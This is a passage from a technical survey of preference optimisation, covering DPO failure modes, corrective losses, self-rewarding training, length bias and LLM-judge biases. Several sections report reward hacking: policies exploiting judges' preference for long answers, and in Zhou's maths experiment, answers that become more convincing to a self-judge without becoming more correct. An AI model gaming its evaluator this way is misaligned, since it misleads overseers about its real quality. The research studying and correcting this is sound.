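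Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested the usual remedy for overfitting, which is to stop training when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest. With DPO, this did not pick the best checkpoint. Held-out pairs test whether the policy can rank outputs that somebody else wrote, whereas the win rate depends on what the policy writes itself.

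### Probability on outputs that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to what the loss does not constrain. Their example is a prompt with three possible outputs, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A, and no comparisons that include C.

If the reference model gives each output a probability of one third, and the contradictory labels have equal weight, the total loss is lowest, at about 1.39, when A and B are equally probable. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and C 98%, and it stays the same as C approaches 100%.

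The RLHF objective, unlike the DPO loss, includes a KL penalty that distinguishes between these policies. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.04 for the 50–50 policy and by about 0.10 for the policy that nearly always picks C. RLHF therefore favours the second policy only if the reward model scores C highly enough.

Dividing the probabilities of both outputs in a pair by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, and the probability they lose must go to other outputs. This weakness does not depend on contradictory labels, which only give the loss a definite minimum. Xu's earlier example of the weakness needed a reference model that gave one output zero probability, but this example does not.

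To test whether training would lead to the bad solutions, the team trained a small recurrent network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if the loss has many equally good solutions.

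IPO's greater resistance in the summary experiments therefore doesn't come from closing this gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy if the data cover every output the policy can produce. When one output is missing from the data, IPO fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the others. It limits how far training pushes apart the probabilities of two labelled outputs, but not how much probability they lose together.

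The 2024 paper also suggests a token-by-token explanation. The probability a DPO policy gives a token reflects an implicit estimate of how well the text can continue from there. That estimate covers all possible next tokens, including ones that never appear in the data. When β is small, the estimate is close to the value of the most promising continuation, so one overrated token can distort it.

### Why chosen outputs can become less likely

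DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen outputs as well as the rejected ones, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the earlier worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin and the same loss, but the chosen output is only 14% as likely as under the reference model.

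Some of this fall is unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen outputs, so those outputs resemble its own. The log-ratio averaged over the reference model's own outputs equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so this average can never be positive. In the earlier two-answer example, a policy that moves from 50–50 to 90–10 has an average log-ratio of −0.51 on the reference model's outputs, even if the move is a clear improvement.

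Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the average fall in the chosen outputs' log-probability. Win rates again rose and then declined as the chosen outputs became less likely, so a falling probability is not in itself a sign of failure.

A large fall in the preferred output's probability can do serious harm, though. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every run. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The fall can therefore happen without conflict between different training examples.

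Similarity between the chosen and rejected outputs appears to matter in ordinary datasets too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) names it as an important cause of the fall in the chosen outputs' probability, and reports that their average probability also falls on test data. Similar outputs depend on many of the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected output less likely can easily affect the chosen one.

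According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an output's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the policy's current rewards. If an output would win 70% of its comparisons but the policy already implies 80%, the next update tends to make it less likely.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, connect the fall to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset. For each of those outputs, this partial penalty is smallest when the policy gives it 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this objective gives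 every output in the dataset at most 1/e of its reference probability. The proof concerns ideal solutions, which a real training run may not reach.

### Changing the loss

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that much over-optimisation comes from the algorithm and not from a lack of information in the data. A cautious method would avoid outputs that are poorly covered by the data, but the KL penalty is too weak to ensure this. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as before.

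Their method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm:

log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] becomes π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) + log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The extra term is tiny for outputs that have become less likely, but it dominates for outputs that have become much more likely. With the same rewards and β, it limits the increase in an output's probability to a factor of roughly 11.

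One of their examples shows the effect. A prompt has a familiar output of medium quality, a poor output and two rare ones, of which one is good and the other bad. No pair in the data contains either rare output, and the model can represent only two reward functions, which differ in which rare output they favour. Both fit the data equally well, so training may settle on the wrong one. With β at 0.1, the formulas for the two methods then give these probabilities:

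| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |

DPO puts almost all its probability on an output that appears in none of the comparisons, and both outputs in the data become less likely. Its average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. With the same wrong reward function, χPO raises the average to 0.36. A larger β would also restrain DPO, but DPO would then learn little when the reward function is right.

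Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can match any policy whose typical outputs the data cover well, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires data that cover every policy DPO might choose. The proof for χPO assumes that the reference model wrote the outputs in the pairs, which is often untrue in practice.

Pipano and colleagues propose another loss, SquaredPO, which in effect gives each output its own β. If an output becomes half as likely as under the reference model, its β doubles, which counteracts a further fall in likelihood. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summary pairs and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates.

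| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its win rate of 51% means four passes of training barely improved the model. DPO did at least as well after one pass. The researchers set β to 0.01, a tenth of the default in the original DPO paper, which lets the trained model move far from the reference model. They also didn't tune the settings for SquaredPO.

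DPO and SquaredPO differed more clearly in the probabilities of individual summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in DPO's first pass, 99.6% became less likely again in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did.

### The fall on GPT-4's labels

Barla and colleagues trained several models with seven or eight billion parameters, and one with 34 billion, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably.

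AlpacaEval 2 also uses an LLM judge, normally a later version of GPT-4. A judge from the same family as the labeller therefore rated the policy's answers lower as training on the labels continued. A difference between GPT-4's preferences and people's can't easily explain that decline. It looks more like the drift in Gao's experiment, in which the policy moves to outputs where the old labels poorly predict which answers the labeller would prefer.

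The team's remedy, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them so that an answer gets a high probability only if every policy gives it one. If two policies give an answer 20% and one gives it 1%, the combination starts from roughly 1%, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The policies should make different errors about unfamiliar answers, so few of those errors remain in the combination.

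With two or three policies in the group, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. The researchers compared it with χPO and with a method that adds supervised fine-tuning to DPO, taking each method's best checkpoint:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so χPO's guarantee doesn't apply here. PEPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing which models wrote the answers, but it covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO because several policies have to evaluate each token. With the 7B models, larger groups of policies did worse because each policy had less training data.

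PEPO relies on the policies making different mistakes. If GPT-4 labelled all the pairs and consistently favoured a certain kind of wrong answer, every policy in the group would learn to favour it too, so checking whether they agree would not rule it out.

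## A model that judges its own answers: self-rewarding training and longer outputs

Most of the judges so far were separate models that stayed fixed while the policy changed. In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them and trains on its own scores, so every update changes the judge as well as the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that two rounds of this training improved a model's answers, according to both GPT-4 and people. The answers also more than doubled in length, which makes it hard to tell how much better they really were.

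### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan's team, at Meta and New York University, started from Llama 2 70B, an open model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. About 3,200 examples showed how to answer a prompt, and 1,630 showed how to judge an answer. To make the judging examples, the researchers had a model write assessments with scores and kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The resulting model, M1, could both answer prompts and judge answers.

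In each round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts by imitating existing ones. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt, then scores each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary from run to run, so the researchers average three for each answer. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output, unless their scores are equal. DPO on these pairs, with β at 0.1, produces the model for the next round.

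M1 produced the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 produced the 6,942 pairs used to train M3. The labels are therefore fresh only at the start of each round, whereas in Guo's online DPO they were fresh at every step.

Yuan and colleagues argue that self-rewarding training removes a limit on how good the policy can become. An ordinary reward model learns from a limited set of human preferences and then stays frozen, so its mistakes constrain the policy. Judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task. If training makes the model better at following instructions in general, it should also become a better judge, produce better pairs and improve further in the next round. The researchers expected this effect to level off eventually.

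The training still relied on input from outside the model. Human rankings had shaped the judging examples, another model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the policy to decide when to stop training.

### What changed from round to round

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
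| MT-Bench: maths, coding and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Correct on school maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. M3 scored 20.44%, higher than Claude 2 and one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4, which was striking at the time for a model fine-tuned on so little human data.

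The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Before training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on examples filtered using human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. The test used 541 answers, so chance could explain part of that rise. The scoring prompt made a much larger difference. With another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, the model without judging examples agreed with human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs.

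The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The self-rewarding models' advantage over a fine-tuned baseline grew with each round of training, as it had when GPT-4 was the judge. This supports GPT-4's verdict, but the sample was small, and people may also favour longer answers.

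Mathematics improved least. The MT-Bench score for maths, coding and reasoning rose by a third of a point from a low level. Accuracy fell slightly on school maths, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues note that their starting prompts contained few reasoning problems, and suggest that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. A model that judges its own answers also has trouble recognising the right solution to a problem it can't solve, a weakness that a maths test with an answer key can expose.

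The growth in length could account for much of the rise in win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling Claude 2.1 to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate on the same test from 15.7% to 24.4%, without any training. That 8.7-point gain is close to the 10.5 points the self-rewarding model gained over two rounds.

### Where the extra length comes from

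A longer answer is often better because it covers more of what the user needs, so a preference for length is partly justified. In human preference data, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Chosen replies in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. For Reddit summaries, the difference is 8%.

DPO greatly exaggerates these differences. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets. Its outputs were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β made the model's outputs longer. People had labelled all the data, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by replacing the LLM judge with human labellers.

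Park's team traced the growth in length to the implicit reward. That reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own answers, many of which were longer than anything in the data. The policy had learned a rule that worked on the labelled pairs but badly overvalued length on answers outside that set.

An LLM judge can add a length bias of its own, as Zheng's experiment with padded lists showed. In a self-rewarding loop, that bias can build up. If the judge gives the longest of four answers the highest score, DPO makes the next model write longer answers, so the next round's four candidates start out longer. In a fixed dataset, by contrast, the labelled answers stay the same length throughout training.

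### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues corrected the problem by subtracting a small cost, α, for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The rest of the DPO derivation stays the same, and the loss gains one term:

loss = −log σ(margin + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

As before, |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected outputs. If the chosen output is longer, the new term attributes part of its win to the extra length, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen output is shorter, it must have won despite being shorter, so the pair counts for more.

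Suppose α is 0.01, the outputs differ by 50 tokens and training has just begun, so the margin is zero. In ordinary DPO, the pair's gradient weight is 0.5 whichever output is longer. With the new term, the weight is 0.38 if the chosen output is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter.

Length regularisation kept outputs much closer to their original length and caused no statistically significant change in win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Raising β can also shorten outputs, but it limits all other learning too. At the same average length, length-regularised models with a small β had win rates up to nearly 20% higher on dialogue, and 15% higher on summaries, than ordinary DPO models with a β of 0.5.

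The experiment also suggests why the original DPO dialogue results peaked early. In Park's run on the same data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-regularised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Ordinary DPO may therefore have learned to write longer answers first, because length was the easiest feature to learn, and then learned little else.

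### Length-controlled win rates

A developer who corrects for length in training still needs a test that doesn't reward it. Dubois and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

P(model wins) = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction)

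The model term represents the overall difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term adjusts for how hard each prompt is. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on length for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The researchers get the length-controlled win rate by fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts.

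For example, if the length term for one prompt is 0.8 and the other two terms add up to −0.5, the model has a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 38%.

The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved several models up or down the ranking. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29% to 40%, while a DPO-tuned Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 35% to 30%.

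Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval against human opinion using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers showed that someone could game the method by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. This raised one model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard in the regression reduced it only to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate is reliable only if a model writes both short and long answers. If nearly all its answers are long, the regression has to extrapolate how the judge would treat short ones.

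### Controlling length inside the loop

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, corrected for length when choosing the pairs. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each one 11 times. For the preferred output, the researchers chose the shortest answer with an average score near the top, rather than always the highest-scoring one. For the rejected output, they chose the longest answer with a score near the bottom.

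A setting called ρ determines what counts as near. If the scores for a prompt range from 2.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.1, answers that score at least 4.6 are in the top group and those that score at most 3.0 are in the bottom group. If ρ is zero, length has no influence. The table shows how ρ affected the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding training.

| ρ | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
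|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 34.7% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 2,005 |
| 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 1,806 |

The length-controlled win rate hardly changes, so the correction seems to have made the policy's answers shorter but not worse. A developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would turn the correction off. Filtering the pairs by answer length instead, with a cut-off of 2,500 characters, gave lower win rates on both measures than setting ρ to 0.1.

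### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A length penalty can shift training towards some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a widely used open reward model and GRPO. They trained with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, and repeated each run four times.

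| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its factual accuracy fell sharply. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have noticed the shorter answers but missed the decline. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

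Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because expressing doubt takes words. Other useful content takes words too. A separate analysis examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who were at fault in a personal conflict. The answers that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest. A preference for brevity could therefore encourage flattery, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in how often the model gave in to users.

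The researchers also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction worked, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward can improve one policy and damage another, depending on the reference model, so a developer has to train a policy with the correction and measure its quality and its other biases. Lamparth's team reviewed 30 published corrections, including length-regularised DPO and length-controlled win rates, and none came with all of this evidence.

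The experiment used reinforcement learning with a reward model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in DPO, but the theory applies to both. Geng's results with bold headings and Blank's with sycophancy suggest that models trained with DPO can also pick up features nobody meant to teach.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality justifies. It should do little harm inside Yuan's loop, because the model wrote all four answers, and if it overrates each by the same amount, their order doesn't change. Self-preference is a greater concern when a judge compares its own answers with other models', as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

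The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answers, but a strong model may deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to estimate the win rate a model deserves, and subtracts that from the win rate the model gives itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against a Llama model of similar size, while the three outside judges gave it 54.5%, so there was no sign of self-preference in this comparison. In a separate check on 100 prompts, the outside judges agreed with people 74% of the time.

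Small models seemed far more biased than large ones on this measure, but poor judgement can produce the same result. In comparisons with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave itself 41.7 percentage points more wins than it deserved, while one with 14 billion gave itself 2.1 points more. A model that deserves to win 5% of comparisons but picks winners at random will give itself 50%, an excess of 45 points without any favouritism.

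Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by comparing answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. They also tested whether each model could recognise a clearly better answer. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and they counted how often it picked its own both times. As a baseline, they measured how often it picked a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

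| Judge | Picked its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer. The most biased judges became about a third less biased on average when they chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

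The baseline mainly corrects for how consistently a judge chooses when the order of the answers changes. It doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for the style it uses. Chen's results suggest that style matters. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, the excess for a small Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The distinction may make little difference to a developer who trains on the labels, since the policy moves towards the judge's style either way.

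### Preference leakage

An evaluation judge can also favour a model that has learned from the judge itself, from a model built from the judge or trained on its outputs, or from another model in the same family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name.

To measure leakage, Li's team fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers from different teachers, then had the teachers judge the copies. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, and the leakage score is the average of the two results, 20%. Both judges are given the same answers, so a real difference in quality can't by itself produce a positive score.

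For Mistral-7B students with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the leakage score was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, it was close to zero. The 23.6% score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the teachers' families, and to 2.8% when they were older models from those families. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on subjective ones.

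Those students had copied their teachers' answers. When the teachers only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score was just 5.2%, probably because a choice transfers much less of a judge's style than a full answer does. Using the same model to judge both training and evaluation may therefore inflate results less than using a teacher to evaluate a student that copied its answers.

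The leakage score detects only preferences that the judges don't share. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate long answers, they will agree about the students and the score will be zero. Yuan's results also relied on a separate evaluator, GPT-4, which hadn't labelled the self-rewarding model's pairs, but this offers little protection against length bias if both judges favour long answers.

### When self-rewarding helps, stalls or degrades

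In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the policy already gives it. With β at 1, the best policy after each round is the old one with every probability squared and rescaled so that they add up to one. If the model starts by giving two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether that answer is right or wrong.

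Their main theorem limits how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of pairs in each round and T is the number of rounds. The starting model's uncertainty, κ₀, is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives its most likely answer. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives its most likely answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model.

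The formula is less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. By definition, c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that remains. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the limit. Long answers also make κ₀ very large. If the answer a model is most likely to give has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and κ₀ is about 38,000. By comparison, Yuan's first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs. Above all, the theorem concerns how probable a model's most likely answer is, not whether that answer is correct.

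A judge that has learned from human rankings adds information the policy's own probabilities may lack. In experiments, self-rewarding loops with such a judge improve the answers for a few rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compared ordinary self-rewarding training with a version that also trained the judge. In that version, the model compared pairs of its own judgements, and DPO made the better ones more likely. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 25.5% before the first round.

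| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding training had almost stopped producing gains by the fourth round, and on a harder set of prompts its score fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a change well within the margin of error. Meta-Rewarding was still improving on both tests, though it brought only slight gains in mathematics.

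The answers improved even though the judge was poor at close comparisons. On 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 about 60% of the time after four rounds, excluding ties. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, as it did to create training pairs, GPT-4 agreed about which was better 79% of the time. A weak judge can apparently still provide useful labels if the answers in each pair differ enough in quality.

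Separating good answers from better ones becomes harder as training continues, because the scores bunch together near the top of the scale. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for the same set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, then fell.

Training the judge on its own comparisons also created biases. When the model compared two judgements of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also became more likely to pick whichever judgement came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the last two, the model learned only from its scores for answers. Other developers have tried to build better judges by training them to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

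## A maths test with a hidden answer key: approval rises and accuracy does not

GPT-4 and people evaluated Yuan's self-rewarding models, and both may have favoured longer answers. School maths allows a cleaner test because each problem has one right answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used DPO to train a model on its own verdicts about its maths answers, and measured its accuracy against a hidden answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

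### The experiment

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, and the questions were school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then acted as a reference-free judge. It was given the question, the working and the final answer, and it scored each answer between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Each training pair used an accepted answer as the chosen output and a rejected answer to the same question as the rejected output. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs, with β set to 0.1.

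Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and made it answer in a fixed format. The model can solve most of the problems when it reasons first, but these restrictions kept its accuracy low, so the judge had many wrong answers to accept or reject.

Zhou measured accuracy by checking the policy's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the published solutions. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to these solutions, and they were not used in training.

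### From accuracy to approval

The approval rate depends on how many answers are right and on how the judge treats right and wrong ones. If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts), then

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, the policy was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones:

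0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

About seven in ten of the accepted answers were therefore wrong before training began. If the training questions were similar, most of the first preference pairs contained two wrong answers. The policy could learn little from such a pair except which mistakes the judge accepts.

After training, accuracy was 20.2%. In one of the three runs, the judge accepted 96.5% of right answers and 90.6% of wrong ones, so its verdicts hardly distinguished the two. Together, these figures give an approval rate of 92%, compared with an average of 93.8% over all three runs.

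### Why weak policies are the most exposed

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the formula gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything. It can therefore reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

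The gap can't exceed this limit because approval can't exceed 100%. Zhou presents the limit as a testable prediction, but experiments can show only how close the gap comes to it.

| Policy and test | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
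| Qwen3-4B, harder variant of school maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions that invite misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The large gap therefore depends on a policy that Zhou had deliberately weakened. When the policy was allowed to reason, which is closer to how developers train such models, the gap was under nine points, although the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The 54% figure comes from a single run.

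A reasoning model can show the same problem when the task is hard enough. Without any further training, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with reasoning on, and then pick the one it judged best. Compared with taking one program at random, this selection increased the gap from 20 points to 59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

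### What caused the rise

DPO itself did not cause approval to rise without accuracy. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and the questions but labelled the pairs by whether the final answer exactly matched the key. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching comparison with the judge's labels, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

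A model that judges itself could also become a more lenient judge during training. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models to write answers made them accept too many answers when judging. Zhou checked for this by freezing the original judge and showing it the trained policy's answers to 128 test questions. The frozen judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65% before the policy was trained, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly accepted wrong answers had tidy working but wrong arithmetic. They were also shorter on average, which rules out the length bias seen in self-rewarding training.

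Practice on a few hundred questions made the policy more convincing on new ones, and the reason is less obvious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO and a range of judges to train models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model repeated it for that question, but only 9% of the effect reached new questions. Rewarding the form of an answer, such as its length, affected new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Zhou's judge saw the working as well as the result, so the policy may have learned a way of setting out its working that looks right on any question.

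The effect does not appear every time. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, approval did not rise. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B than with Qwen, probably because Llama was a strict judge that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

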